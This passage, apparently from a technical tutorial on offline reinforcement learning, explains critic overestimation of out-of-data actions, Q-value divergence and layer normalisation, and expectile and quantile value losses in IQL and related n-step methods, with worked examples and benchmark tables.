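*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* measured this on four D4RL datasets. It trained each critic with the SARSA target, then trained a policy to pick the action with the highest value. It compared the average length of the policy's action vectors with that of the logged actions, both as fractions of the greatest possible length. It repeated the test with layer normalisation in the critic, which rescales the signals inside the network.

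| Dataset | Logged actions | Highest-scoring actions | Highest-scoring actions, with layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Pen (a robot hand turning a pen) | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| AntMaze, smallest maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| AntMaze, largest maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The logged actions were roughly 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum strength, while the actions the critic scored highest were almost always at the limit. A SARSA target never contains an unlogged action, so bootstrapping from overestimates cannot explain this result. The high scores for extreme actions must come from how the network extrapolates beyond the data. Training a critic only on logged actions therefore does not make it safe to search that critic for the best action.

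A policy at the limit in all four datasets is hard to explain by good control alone, although maximum force is sometimes the right choice and the log may have included strong actions despite an average length of 0.62. The table does not show how much the extreme actions would have reduced return.

### Divergence as self-excitation

When training does bootstrap from the highest-scoring action, the straight-line growth also strengthens the loop described earlier, in which raising a logged pair's value raises its target. In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) call this loop self-excitation and work out when it occurs.

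Take one logged pair x with the target r + γQ(x*), where x* is the next state together with its highest-scoring action. Let k(x, y) measure how strongly an update that changes Q(x) also changes Q(y). It is the dot product of the gradients of the two outputs with respect to the network's weights, which is the neural tangent kernel of the network at that moment. Suppose Q(x) is below its target by a gap g. One gradient step with learning rate η raises Q(x) by η·k(x, x)·g and raises Q(x*) by η·k(x, x*)·g. The target therefore rises too, and the new gap is

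g × [ 1 + η ( γ k(x, x*) − k(x, x) ) ]

The gap grows if γk(x, x*) is larger than k(x, x), as in the three-state example by Gulcehre and colleagues, where β is the ratio k(x, x*)/k(x, x) and γβ is above 1.

The gap can grow only if the gradient at x* is more than 1/γ times as long as the gradient at x, because a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. Straight-line extrapolation makes this likely, since a small change in a line's slope barely moves points near the origin but moves distant points a lot. Yue and colleagues proved that, in a two-layer ReLU network, the kernel between a point and a multiple of that point grows in proportion to the multiple. In an example with two inputs, an update that changed the prediction at (0.1, 0.2) changed the prediction at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much.

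With many logged pairs, each update affects every target, and the condition involves a matrix:

A = γ G(X*, X) − G(X, X)

Here G(X, X) contains the kernel values between logged pairs, and G(X*, X) contains those between the logged pairs and the highest-scoring pairs in the targets. Each training step multiplies the vector of errors by I + ηA, where I is the identity matrix. The errors grow without limit exactly when A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, because some pattern of errors then gets larger at every step. Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue of A the self-excite eigenvalue measure, or SEEM, and use it as a warning of divergence.

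In tests that trained TD3 with different discount factors, larger factors gave larger SEEM values, and a positive SEEM coincided with the critic's values later passing a million. Within a run, the critic's values stayed stable until SEEM rose sharply.

The theory also predicts when training will fail. A two-layer network was trained with plain gradient descent on a small problem where every reward, and therefore every true value, was zero. In this case, the inverse of the error should fall in a straight line and reach zero when training collapses. A line fitted to steps 450 to 500 reached zero at step 605, the same step at which the network's outputs became invalid numbers. With the more common Adam optimiser, the theory predicts slower growth, proportional to time raised to the power of the number of layers. The values of three-layer critics on D4RL tasks did grow roughly with the cube of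 time.

The proof assumes very small learning steps and that, at some point in training, the highest-scoring actions and the kernel (apart from its overall scale) stop changing. Infinite width would keep the kernel constant, but Yue and colleagues did not need to assume it because they observed both kinds of stability in finite networks on their D4RL locomotion and AntMaze tasks. They could not explain why this stability occurs. During divergence, the highest-scoring actions moved to the limits of the action range and stayed there, which helps keep the target's action fixed.

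The larger limitation is that the analysis leaves out the slow target network and any constraint that keeps the policy close to the data. In separate tests on reduced datasets, adding a slow target network and then a second critic made divergence less common. SEEM is a well-tested account of a simplified algorithm, and full methods can be more stable than SEEM predicts. *AdamO* (2026) applies a similar kernel analysis to the optimiser and reports that values diverged on a pen-turning task when the update matrix had a spectral radius (largest absolute eigenvalue) above 1.

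Complete offline RL algorithms can still diverge when data are scarce. Yue and colleagues kept a random 1% of the transitions in nine locomotion datasets and saw values diverge in every algorithm they tested, including IQL. A sample that small rarely includes the transition that follows a given next state, so a training target can depend on the value of a state without data even if the algorithm avoids unlogged actions.

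### What layer normalisation changes

Layer normalisation takes the outputs of one layer for a single input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The rescaled outputs have the same overall size however large the input was. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, used this to derive a limit on the critic's values. If ψ is the normalised signal in the last hidden layer and w the weights that turn it into a value, then

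|Q(s,a)| = |w · relu(ψ)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖ψ‖ ≤ ‖w‖

when the normalisation gives ψ a length of at most 1. (The usual version gives it a larger fixed length, which multiplies the limit by a constant.) The limit holds for every action, logged or not, and for a network of any width. To illustrate it, Ball and colleagues trained a two-layer network on points in a circle of radius 0.5, where the correct output was the distance from the centre. Without normalisation the predictions kept growing outside the circle, and with it they levelled off.

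The inequality does not show that unlogged actions are unlikely to get values much higher than those in the data, although Ball and colleagues infer this from it. The weights w can be large enough to allow values far above any true return, and they change during training.

Yue and colleagues studied how layer normalisation affects self-excitation. In a two-layer network with layer normalisation, the kernel between a logged point and a distant one stays below a constant instead of growing with distance, so an update to a logged pair has a limited effect on the value of an extreme action. They describe their argument that this lowers SEEM as intuitive, not rigorous, but their experiments support it. On Walker2d medium-expert data, layer normalisation kept SEEM low and the values stable. Weight normalisation, which rescales weights instead of signals, helped less. Dropout and weight decay did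 not prevent divergence, and batch normalisation led to large oscillations.

Layer normalisation improved scores most where divergence had been worst. Diffusion Q-learning, an actor-critic method whose policy also learns to imitate the data, averaged 75.4 on six AntMaze datasets at its best checkpoints but only 29.6 at the end of training, so it often reached a good policy and then lost it. Layer normalisation raised the final average to 73.1. With 1% of the locomotion data, it raised the nine-task total from 50 to about 300 for CQL, a method that lowers the critic's values for unlogged actions. With the full locomotion data, it made little difference. *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also found that layer normalisation in the critic made training more stable for TD3+BC, which adds a cloning term to TD3. The paper tested only two datasets, with three random seeds each.

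*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) later proved that a critic with layer normalisation and a suitable penalty on its weights meets a standard stability criterion once its layers are wider than some finite size. This is closer to practice than a result that assumes infinite width, but it does not guarantee that the critic's values for unlogged actions are correct.

Layer normalisation can therefore stop values from growing without limit and still leave the highest value at an extreme action, as the measurements of action length showed. If the best logged action is worth 4 and the critic levels off at 4.1 outside the data, a policy that maximises the critic still leaves the data. In the four-action example, layer normalisation might keep D's value at 14 instead of letting it climb, but a greedy policy would still choose D. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling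 in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* repeated the circle test with a three-layer network and found that, even with layer normalisation, predictions outside the circle stayed too high compared with those inside. To lower them, the paper scales up the rewards and penalises impossible actions.

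## How an expectile loss stands in for the maximum over actions

A second critic or layer normalisation may lower D's value of 14 or stop it from climbing, but a target that takes the maximum over all actions still depends on an estimate that no data supports. IQL avoids using that estimate by fitting a state value V(s) to the critic's values for logged actions, with a loss that pulls V(s) above their average and towards the highest.

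### The balance condition

Let u = Q(s,a) − V(s) be the amount by which a logged action's value exceeds the state value. The expectile loss is

L(u) = |τ − 1(u < 0)| u²

where 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise, and the expectile level τ is a number between 0 and 1. An action worth more than V(s) adds τu² to the loss, and an action worth less adds (1 − τ)u². At τ = 0.9, setting V(s) one unit below an action's value costs nine times as much as setting it one unit above. At τ = 0.5 both weights are one half, and the best V(s) is the ordinary mean.

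The best V(s) at any other level is the point where the slope of the average loss is zero. The slope is −2 times the average of the weighted differences, so the positive and negative differences must cancel:

τ × E[ max(Q − V, 0) ] = (1 − τ) × E[ max(V − Q, 0) ]

Here E averages over the logged actions in s. So τ times the mean excess above V equals (1 − τ) times the mean shortfall below it, where an action on the other side of V counts as zero. Raising V shrinks the excess and enlarges the shortfall, so exactly one value of V makes these two products equal. Statisticians call this value the τ-expectile, which Newey and Powell studied in econometrics in 1987.

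In the four-action example, the log took A (worth 0) 55% of the time, B (worth 4) 40% and C (worth 10) 5%. For τ = 0.7, guess that V lies between A and B. Then B and C supply the excess and A supplies the shortfall:

0.7 × [0.40(4 − V) + 0.05(10 − V)] = 0.3 × 0.55V, which gives V = 1.47 / 0.48 = 3.06

The answer does lie between 0 and 4, so the guess was right. At τ = 0.9, V rises past B, which then counts towards the shortfall:

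0.9 × 0.05(10 − V) = 0.1 × [0.55V + 0.40(V − 4)], which gives V = 0.61 / 0.14 = 4.36

| How V is set | V(s′) | Target for the action leading to s′ (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.5 (the SARSA average) | 2.10 | 1.89 |
| τ = 0.7 | 3.06 | 2.76 |
| τ = 0.9 | 4.36 | 3.92 |
| τ = 0.99 | 8.66 | 7.79 |
| Best logged action | 10 | 9 |
| Maximum over all four actions | 14 | 12.6 |

Action D does not appear in these sums, so the four expectiles would be the same whether the critic assigned it a value of 14 or 14 million.

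In practice, training reaches the balance through many small gradient steps. At τ = 0.9 and V = 4.36, each sample of C pushes V up in proportion to 0.9 × 5.64 = 5.08, while each sample of A pulls it down in proportion to 0.1 × 4.36 = 0.44. C's push is almost twelve times as strong, but A is eleven times as common, and B supplies the rest of the downward pull.

How close V comes to the best logged value depends on how often the log took the best action. Suppose one action is worth 1 and has a share p of the log, and all the others are worth 0. The balance condition then gives

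V = τp / [ τp + (1 − τ)(1 − p) ]

At τ = 0.9, V is 0.9 if the good action makes up half the log but only 0.32 if it makes up 5%. The same τ can therefore nearly maximise in one state and come much closer to averaging in another. Giving a rare good action less weight is sensible if its value might be a fluke. But the loss depends only on the action's share of the data, not on the amount of data, so one good action in twenty visits gives the same V as 50,000 in a million.

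### Implicit Q-learning, step by step

IQL trains V and the critic side by side. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of logged transitions (s, a, r, s′).
2. Move V(s) towards the τ-expectile with a gradient step on L(Q(s,a) − V(s)). Q here is the lower of two target critics.
3. Move Q(s,a) towards r + γV(s′) with ordinary squared error.
4. Move the target critics slightly towards the current ones.

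The critic evaluates only logged state-action pairs. The target for Q uses V(s′), which summarises the values of the actions in s′, so it does not need the next action. A separate step trains the policy by cloning the logged actions with more weight on the better ones, and the policy does not affect the values. At τ = 0.5 the procedure estimates the same values as SARSA, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches Q-learning restricted to logged actions.

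*Learning While Deploying* (2026), which trains general-purpose robot policies across a fleet, still uses the asymmetric bootstrap, but it replaces the single expectile with a model of the whole distribution of values and takes a quantile of that distribution.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 carries the effect of good decisions back over many moves. Suppose a route to a goal worth 1 passes five junctions, and the logged policy takes the correct turn at each one 20% of the time. Any wrong turn ends the episode with a reward of 0. Ignoring the discount, SARSA values the start of the route at 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. At τ = 0.9, each junction is worth 69% of what the correct turn leads to, so the start is worth 0.16. At τ = 0.99, the start is worth 0.82.

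The right turn has the higher value at every junction in all three cases, so even SARSA would rank the turns correctly if its critic were perfectly accurate. But a network's errors can easily exceed a difference of 0.0003. In the U-shaped maze of Kostrikov and colleagues, SARSA failed, while IQL with τ = 0.95 produced values close to optimal.

### What the theorems establish

Kostrikov and colleagues analyse the exact solutions of the two losses, V_τ and Q_τ, and prove three things about them.

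Raising τ never lowers V_τ in any state. For the same action values, a higher expectile is at least as large as a lower one, and the proof applies this at the current step, then at each later step of the trajectory.

The expectile V_τ(s) is a weighted average of the logged actions' values, so it never exceeds the largest of them.

As τ approaches 1, V_τ(s) approaches that best value:

V_τ(s) → max Q*(s,a), over actions with μ(a|s) > 0

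Here Q* is the value of acting as well as possible using only actions the logged policy μ might choose. When τ is close to 1, shortfalls carry little weight in the loss, so V rises until almost no excess remains. In the example, the limit is 10, not 14.

These results assume bounded values and an exact solution of both losses, which would require unlimited network capacity and no sampling error. The condition μ(a|s) > 0 also excludes no actions if the logged policy adds Gaussian noise, because every action then has some chance of being taken. The maximum therefore covers all of them, including D. With unlimited data this would do no harm, because the log would contain D's outcomes and the critic would learn its true value of 2. But a finite log may never include D, so the theorems describe the ideal solution and do not limit the error of a critic trained on a real dataset. Kostrikov and colleagues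 note that a larger τ also makes the optimisation harder, and they treat it as a setting to tune, using 0.7 for the locomotion tasks and 0.9 for AntMaze.

There has been some confusion about whether the repeated updates converge. *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which uses low expectiles to make policies cautious, states that the expectile update is no longer a contraction when the level is above one half. A contraction brings any two value functions closer together by a fixed factor, so repeating it leads to the same answer from any starting point.

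The 2024 statement is mistaken, because the one-step expectile update is a contraction with factor γ at every expectile level. Suppose two critics differ by at most c everywhere. Adding c to every action value adds exactly c to the expectile, and raising action values never lowers it, so the two expectiles also differ by at most c. Discounting then reduces the difference to at most γc. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the same property to prove the contraction in *Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization*. Above one half, the expectile does lose its interpretation as a worst case over possible environments and becomes a best case.

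### When each state appears only once

The balance condition averages over the logged actions in one state, but a robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, as Hu, Ye and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalizable Episodic Memory for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A typical logged state therefore has only one action, and the expectile of a single value is that value for any τ.

A value network that memorised its training data would set V(s) = Q(s,a) for every logged pair, bringing the loss to zero. The target r + γV(s′) would then equal the SARSA target, r + γQ(s′,a′), so IQL with τ = 0.99 would become SARSA.

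The expectile works in practice because a smooth network gives similar states similar values. Suppose the state in the four-action example is really twenty slightly different positions in a corridor, and the log contains A at eleven of them, B at eight and C at one. A smooth V gives all twenty positions about the same value, 4.36 at τ = 0.9. A V that memorised the data would give 0 at the eleven positions with A, 4 at the eight with B and 10 at the one with C. With the memorised V, an earlier action that leads to these positions equally often would get their average, 2.1, before discounting.

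Kostrikov and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They say that IQL uses the network's ability to generalise to estimate the value of the best action in a state without evaluating the critic on that action. IQL therefore generalises across states instead of actions. At a position where the log took A, V is 4.36 partly because C worked well at another position. This estimate is sound only if C would have worked about as well where the log took A.

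Yang and colleagues make this dependence explicit by defining the expectile in a state over the actions logged in the k nearest states of the dataset. With k = 1, the expectile in a logged state is the value of the one action logged there, as in SARSA. With k equal to the size of the dataset, it covers every logged action, including those taken only in very different states. A neural network has no setting like k, so how widely it averages is controlled only indirectly, through its size, training time and representation of states.

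Too much smoothing also causes errors, and an upper expectile turns them into overestimates. Suppose a maze has a thin wall, with states worth 10 on one side and 2 on the other. If the network cannot tell the two sides apart and the log contains them equally often, the mean is 6, but the expectile at τ = 0.9 is 9.2. The states worth 2 are then estimated at 9.2, although no action available there leads to a value of 10.

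### Lucky transitions

Kostrikov and colleagues first considered a simpler design without V. It applies the expectile loss directly to the SARSA error, r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a), which pulls Q(s,a) towards the higher targets. The targets for a logged pair (s,a) vary because the log contains different next actions a′, and the expectile should favour the better ones. But if the environment is random, the targets also vary because the same action can lead to different next states, so the loss also raises Q(s,a) when a high target comes from a lucky transition rather than a good next action.

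Suppose a state has two logged actions. The safe one always leads to a state worth 3. The gamble leads to a state worth 10 one time in ten and otherwise to a state worth 0. Ignoring the discount, the gamble's true value is 1, but the 0.9-expectile of its outcomes is 5, because 0.9 × 0.1 × (10 − 5) equals 0.1 × 0.9 × (5 − 0). A critic trained to predict this expectile therefore prefers the gamble.

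IQL avoids the problem by handling the two sources of variation with separate networks. Q(s,a) uses ordinary squared error, which averages over next states, so the gamble's value is 1 and the safe action's is 3. V(s) then takes the expectile over actions only. If the two actions appear equally often in the log, V is 2.8 at τ = 0.9, slightly below the value of the safe action. In the U-shaped maze, the environment moved the agent to a random state a quarter of the time, and IQL still recovered nearly optimal values. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) applies the expectile loss to agents that collect their own data and gives the same reason for training a separate V.

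Some methods drop Q instead of V and fit V(s) directly to an expectile of r + γV(s′). This again confuses lucky transitions with good actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling* (2022) notes that one such method, VEM, has to assume a deterministic environment. *ROVE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, accepts the same weakness because its data come from sources that describe actions differently, which would make a single Q(s,a) hard to define.

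Park and colleagues built a test for this kind of bias into OGBench. Their "teleport" mazes contain black holes that send the agent to one of three exits at random, and one exit is a dead end. An agent that judges a black hole by its lucky outcomes will walk into it too readily. They compared goal-reaching versions of a V-only method and of IQL, with these average success rates:

| Teleport maze and data | V only | V and Q |
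|---|---|---|
| Point, navigate | 45% | 24% |
| Point, stitch | 44% | 25% |
| Ant, navigate | 39% | 35% |
| Ant, stitch | 39% | 17% |
| Ant, explore | 32% | 7% |

The V-only method, which is exposed to lucky transitions, did better on all five datasets. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bias this causes, because a method without Q must also choose its actions differently, and that may matter more. In the ordinary large ant maze with navigate data, the method with both V and Q did better, with 34% against 16% for V only.

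Assuming that random transitions will turn out well can seriously hurt performance, though. QRL, whose value function relies on deterministic dynamics, had a success rate of 86% in the large point maze and 4% in the teleport maze of the same size. The theoretical case for separating V from Q is clear, but these scores don't show that the separation helps in practice.

### Expectiles on n-step targets

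Later methods have nevertheless returned to applying the expectile loss to Q itself. In online training, *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* (Oren, van der Vaart and colleagues, 2024) used it as the critic's loss in TD3. Performance rose as τ increased to 0.8, then fell at higher values. Two methods from 2026 use it to correct a flaw in n-step targets.

An n-step target adds up n logged rewards before it bootstraps:

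target = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ Q(sₙ, a*)

where a* is an action for the state reached after n steps. Rewards travel n steps back in each update, and a value passes through n times fewer bootstraps on its way to the start of a trajectory, so errors have fewer chances to compound. The drawback is that all the actions after the first one come from the log. The target therefore rates the first action as if the agent had to follow the logged policy for the next n − 1 steps, which is too pessimistic if that policy is mediocre.

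In the four-action example, suppose the first action leads to s′ without a reward, and A, B and C end the episode with rewards of 0, 4 and 10. With γ = 0.9, the two-step targets are 0, 3.6 and 9. Squared error gives their weighted average, 1.89, which is the SARSA estimate. An expectile loss with τ = 0.8 gives 3.22, and higher values of τ come closer to 9. As in IQL, the expectile favours the better decisions in s′, but here it is applied inside the loss for Q.

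*Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss to shrink the memory of an agent that learns online. The agent keeps a small buffer of recent transitions and compresses older ones into a chain of 10-step jumps. The older data come from worse policies, and the expectile offsets the pessimism they cause. The agent bootstraps from the logged action at the end of each jump, so every value used in a target is also updated itself. With a tenth of the usual storage, the method did at least as well as a full buffer across twelve Atari games.

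They also prove that repeated policy improvement with these values reaches the optimal policy in deterministic environments, and they advise against the method in highly random ones. The resulting value depends on n as well as τ. When τ is at least one half, a longer jump never gives a higher value than a shorter one whose length divides it evenly, because good and bad stretches partly cancel in the longer sum before the expectile is applied.

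#### Contraction and bias

Ghanem and Ghogho (August 2026), in *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same loss to robot control in a method called expectile n-step Q-learning (ENQ). ENQ uses the expectile for a different purpose than IQL does, to correct the pessimism of the logged steps. At the end of each n-step segment, it takes a* from the learned policy, so the target can contain an unlogged action. The expectile doesn't protect against the resulting extrapolation, so ENQ relies on a policy trained to stay near the data and, on some tasks, on a penalty where its critics disagree.

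Their first theorem is that the idealised ENQ update, with an exact expectile and an exact maximum in place of a*, is a contraction with factor γⁿ at every τ, in both random and deterministic environments. For two critics evaluated on the same logged segment, the rewards in the targets are the same, so the targets differ only in the bootstrap, by at most γⁿ times the largest difference between the critics. Taking the expectile can't enlarge that difference. For γ = 0.99 and n = 4, the factor is 0.961 per update, compared with 0.99 for a one-step method.

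Contraction guarantees a single fixed point, but that point may differ from the optimal values Q*. To measure the error, Ghanem and Ghogho apply one update to Q* and call the distance between the result and Q* the operator bias. Each logged action after the first may be worse than the best available one, and the drift is the discounted sum of the average gaps at these steps. If the logged actions are worse by 1 on average at each of the three later steps of a 4-step target, the drift at γ = 0.99 is 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 = 2.94.

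In a deterministic environment, the bias of ordinary n-step learning (τ = 0.5) is exactly the negative of the drift, which never shrinks as n increases. Raising τ raises the learned values, but never above Q*. At τ = 1, the bias disappears for any logged state-action pair that the log sometimes follows with near-optimal actions. This result applies to one update of Q* and doesn't prove that repeated updates converge to Q*.

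In a random environment the expectile can overshoot, and the bias satisfies

−drift ≤ bias ≤ −drift + κσ, with κ = (2τ − 1) / (2(1 − τ))

where σ is the standard deviation of the n-step target computed with optimal values. The factor κ comes from the balance condition, which implies that an expectile exceeds the mean by (2τ − 1)/(1 − τ) times the mean excess. The mean excess is at most half the standard deviation. At τ = 0.5, κ is 0, so only the drift remains. It is 1.5 at τ = 0.8, 4 at 0.9 and 49 at 0.99, so the room for optimism grows quickly near the top of the scale.

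The bound is loose. The gamble in the earlier example has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, so at τ = 0.9 the bound allows an overestimate of 12, while the actual overestimate is 4. The bound still shows that the bias cannot be positive as long as κσ is no larger than the drift. If σ equals the drift, τ can be as high as 0.75. In practice neither σ nor the drift is observable, so this condition can't be used to choose τ for a real dataset.

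Ghanem and Ghogho also bound the distance between the final learned values and Q*. Their limit on the noise does not depend on n, but it is far too large to be informative. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, no true value can exceed 100, yet at τ = 0.8 and n = 4 the formula gives an error limit above a million.

#### Benchmark results

The experiments cover 27 tasks, 25 from OGBench and two from RoboMimic, a set of robot-arm tasks with human demonstrations. ENQ used τ = 0.8 and n = 4 on every task. Each agent trained for a million updates on the log and then for a million steps in the environment. The scores come from the end of the second phase, where an agent can correct its overestimates, so they are only indirect evidence about purely offline learning.

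The main competing method is Long-Horizon Q-learning (LQL), also from 2026. It keeps a one-step target and penalises the critic when its values along a logged trajectory violate inequalities that optimal values must satisfy. Some of the policies output one action at a time, and others output a chunk of several actions.

| Tasks | Policy output | Ordinary n-step | LQL | ENQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
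| 20 OGBench tasks | Single actions | 28.5% | 59.0% | 69.0% |
| 20 OGBench tasks | Chunks | not reported | 52.5% | 55.9% |
| 5 giant humanoid mazes | Single actions | 38.4% | 75.7% | 80.9% |
| 2 RoboMimic tasks | Single actions | 42.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| 2 RoboMimic tasks | Chunks | not reported | 54.5% | 62.4% |

ENQ has the higher average in four of the five comparisons with LQL. Its largest lead, ten points, comes almost entirely from the giant ant maze, where it scored 91.4% and LQL scored 53.3%. Across the other three OGBench groups in that row, ENQ averages 61.5% and LQL 60.9%. Ghanem and Ghogho copied the LQL scores from its original paper, which used a lower discount factor in that maze (0.99 instead of 0.995) and a different strength of regularisation towards the data. Those settings may explain part of the gap. The results fit the ENQ paper's description of its method as competitive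 with LQL, with less computation per update.

The tests run in the paper's own code isolate the effect of the expectile better. Across two tasks, two kinds of policy and three values of n, some τ above 0.5 had the highest average in 10 of 12 settings. ENQ also clearly beat an n-step variant of IQL that fits V by expectile and bootstraps from it. That variant used ENQ's settings without separate tuning. Its V also takes the expectile over whole n-step returns, so it lacks one-step IQL's protection against lucky transitions.

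They also tested a cube-stacking task in which random noise disturbed every action before the robot carried it out. At the strongest noise level, ENQ with τ = 0.8 succeeded 59.0% of the time, ordinary n-step learning 48.4% and LQL 5.4%. With τ = 0.95 and a penalty for disagreement between critics, ENQ reached 89.3%, but the same penalty hurt at lower τ. So on this task, a high expectile still helped despite random transitions, provided that the penalty held the value estimates down.

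## The policy each value loss implies, and its distance from the logged policy

Practical settings of τ lie between two extremes, where the critic's values are those of the logged policy or of the best policy within the data. In the four-action example, the expectile of 4.36 at τ = 0.9 must be the average value of some policy that chooses among A, B and C. *IDQL* (Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2023) derives such a policy for a family of losses and calls it the implicit policy, because training never constructs it. Its probabilities show how far from the logged policy each loss moves the critic.

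### From a loss to a policy

Suppose V(s) minimises the average of f(Q(s,a) − V(s)) over the logged actions in s, where f is any convex loss whose slope f′ is zero at zero. The theorem states that V(s) is then the average action value of the policy

π(a|s) = μ(a|s) w(s,a) / Z, with w(s,a) = |f′(Q − V)| / |Q − V|

where Z is the average of w over the logged actions and makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes four steps:

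1. At the minimum, the slope of the average loss is zero, so the average of f′(Q − V) over the logged actions is zero.
2. A convex loss that is flat at zero has a positive slope to the right of zero and a negative one to the left. Its slope therefore has the same sign as Q − V, and f′(Q − V) equals w × (Q − V).
3. Substituting this into step 1, the average of w × (Q − V) over the logged actions is zero.
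4. Dividing by Z turns the weighted log into the policy π. Under π the average of Q − V is zero, so the average of Q is V.

With ordinary squared error, w is the same for every action, so the implicit policy is the logged policy and the critic is a SARSA critic. An asymmetric loss changes the proportions of the logged actions but cannot add new ones. Action D has μ = 0, so its implicit probability is zero whatever value the critic gives it.

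### How far an expectile moves

The slope of the expectile loss is 2τu when u is positive and 2(1 − τ)u when u is negative. Dividing by u and dropping the common factor of 2 gives a weight w of τ for actions worth more than V and 1 − τ for actions worth less. In the example at τ = 0.9, C gets a weight of 0.9, and A and B get 0.1 each. Multiplying these weights by the logged shares gives 0.045 for C, 0.055 for A and 0.04 for B, which add up to 0.14. C's probability therefore rises from 5% to 0.045 / 0.14, or about 32%.

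| Action (value) | Log | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0) | 55% | 34% | 39% | 9% |
| B (4) | 40% | 58% | 29% | 7% |
| C (10) | 5% | 7% | 32% | 84% |
| Average value | 2.10 | 3.06 | 4.36 | 8.66 |

The averages in the last row match the expectiles from the balance condition, but the probabilities do not move steadily towards better actions as τ rises. A, the worst action, is more likely at τ = 0.9 than at τ = 0.7, because V has risen above B's value and A and B now get the same low weight.

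The weights also limit how far the policy can move. No weight is larger than τ, and Z, as an average of the weights, is never smaller than 1 − τ. So

π(a|s) / μ(a|s) = w / Z ≤ τ / (1 − τ)

The implied policy can make a logged action at most 2.3 times as likely as it is in the log at τ = 0.7, 9 times at τ = 0.9, and 99 times at τ = 0.99. By the same argument, no action falls below a ninth of its logged probability at τ = 0.9. Action A makes up 55% of the log, so it keeps a probability of at least 6% however bad it is.

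The implicit policy has the highest average value of any policy that multiplies the logged probabilities by factors between m and mτ/(1 − τ), for some number m. For a given m, the average of Q − V is largest if every action above V gets the top factor and every action below V gets the bottom one. That largest average is m/(1 − τ) times the difference between the two sides of the balance condition, which is zero. So V is the highest average value any such policy can have, and τ sets how unevenly the critic may reweight the log.

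#### Ratios over many steps

The limit applies to each decision, and the ratios multiply over a trajectory. On the route with five junctions, the implicit policy at τ = 0.9 takes the correct turn at each junction 3.5 times as often as the logged policy, so it completes the route about 500 times as often. If ten consecutive decisions reached the limit, their combined ratio would be about 4,800 at τ = 0.7 and 3.5 billion at τ = 0.9.

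A critic with a moderate τ can therefore base its values on sequences that the log almost never contains, as stitching requires. The value at the start of a long task then depends on states near its end that the logged policy seldom reached, so few transitions support the value estimates for those states. Limiting how far each step departs from the logged policy does not prevent this.

#### Other policies with the same average

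The theorem gives one policy whose average value is V(s), but there are others. Taking A 56.4% of the time and C 43.6% also gives 4.36. In *AlignIQL*, He, Shen and colleagues (2024) proposed choosing the one closest to the logged policy. They measured closeness by the KL divergence, the average of log(π/μ) over π's actions, which is zero only if the two policies are identical. The solution multiplies each logged probability by exp(κQ) and rescales the results to sum to 1, with κ set separately in each state so that the policy's average value is V(s). In the example, κ is about 0.23, and the policy takes A 27% of the time, B 49% and C 24%. Its KL divergence from the logged policy is 0.28, compared with 0.37 for the expectile's implicit policy.

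He and colleagues also object that the weights from Hansen-Estruch and colleagues are valid only if V exactly minimizes its loss. Suppose an imperfect value network outputs 6 instead of 4.36. C is still above V and the other two are still below it, so the weights don't change and the resulting average stays at 4.36, which no longer matches V. The exponential form can match the 6 by adjusting κ. But finding κ exactly takes two extra networks and an unstable exponential loss, so the simpler version of their algorithm doesn't match V exactly.

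### Quantiles

The quantile loss applies the same asymmetry to the absolute error instead of the squared error: f(u) = τ|u| for positive u and (1 − τ)|u| for negative u. The V that minimizes this loss is the τ-quantile of the logged actions' values, the lowest number that at least a share τ of those values do not exceed.

| τ | Expectile | Quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.10 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 3.06 | 4 |
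| 0.9 | 4.36 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 8.66 | 10 |

A and B make up 95% of the log, so C has no effect on the quantile until τ passes 0.95, when V jumps from 4 to 10. If the critic mistakenly valued C at 1,000, the quantile at τ = 0.9 would still be 4, while the expectile would rise to 323. The quantile therefore protects the target from rare errors, but it also leaves out rare good actions. At τ = 0.9, it gives the minimum value in the top tenth of logged actions, not their average. With C at its correct value of 10, that top tenth is half B and half C and averages 7.

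On the five-junction route, the threshold makes the quantile value of the start either 1 or 0, ignoring the discount. With τ = 0.9, if the log takes the correct turn 20% of the time at each junction, the quantile at every junction equals the value of the correct turn, so the start is worth 1. If the log takes the correct turn 8% of the time, the start is worth 0. The expectile gives 0.16 and 0.016 for the same two cases.

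The quantile loss also implies a sharper policy than the expectile loss. Its weight is τ/(Q − V) above V and (1 − τ)/(V − Q) below it, which grows without limit as an action's value approaches V. The loss has a corner at zero, so the theorem's condition on the slope fails at that point. In a finite list of actions, some action's value always equals V, and the weights put all the probability on that action. At τ = 0.9 the implicit policy always takes B, and at τ = 0.99 it always takes C. For continuous actions, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues expect the policy to cluster around actions worth about V. The expectile loss limits how much more likely an action can become to a factor of τ/(1 − τ), but the quantile loss has no such limit. C becomes 20 times as likely at τ = 0.99, and the increase could be far greater in a larger set of actions.

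### The exponential loss and the KL penalty

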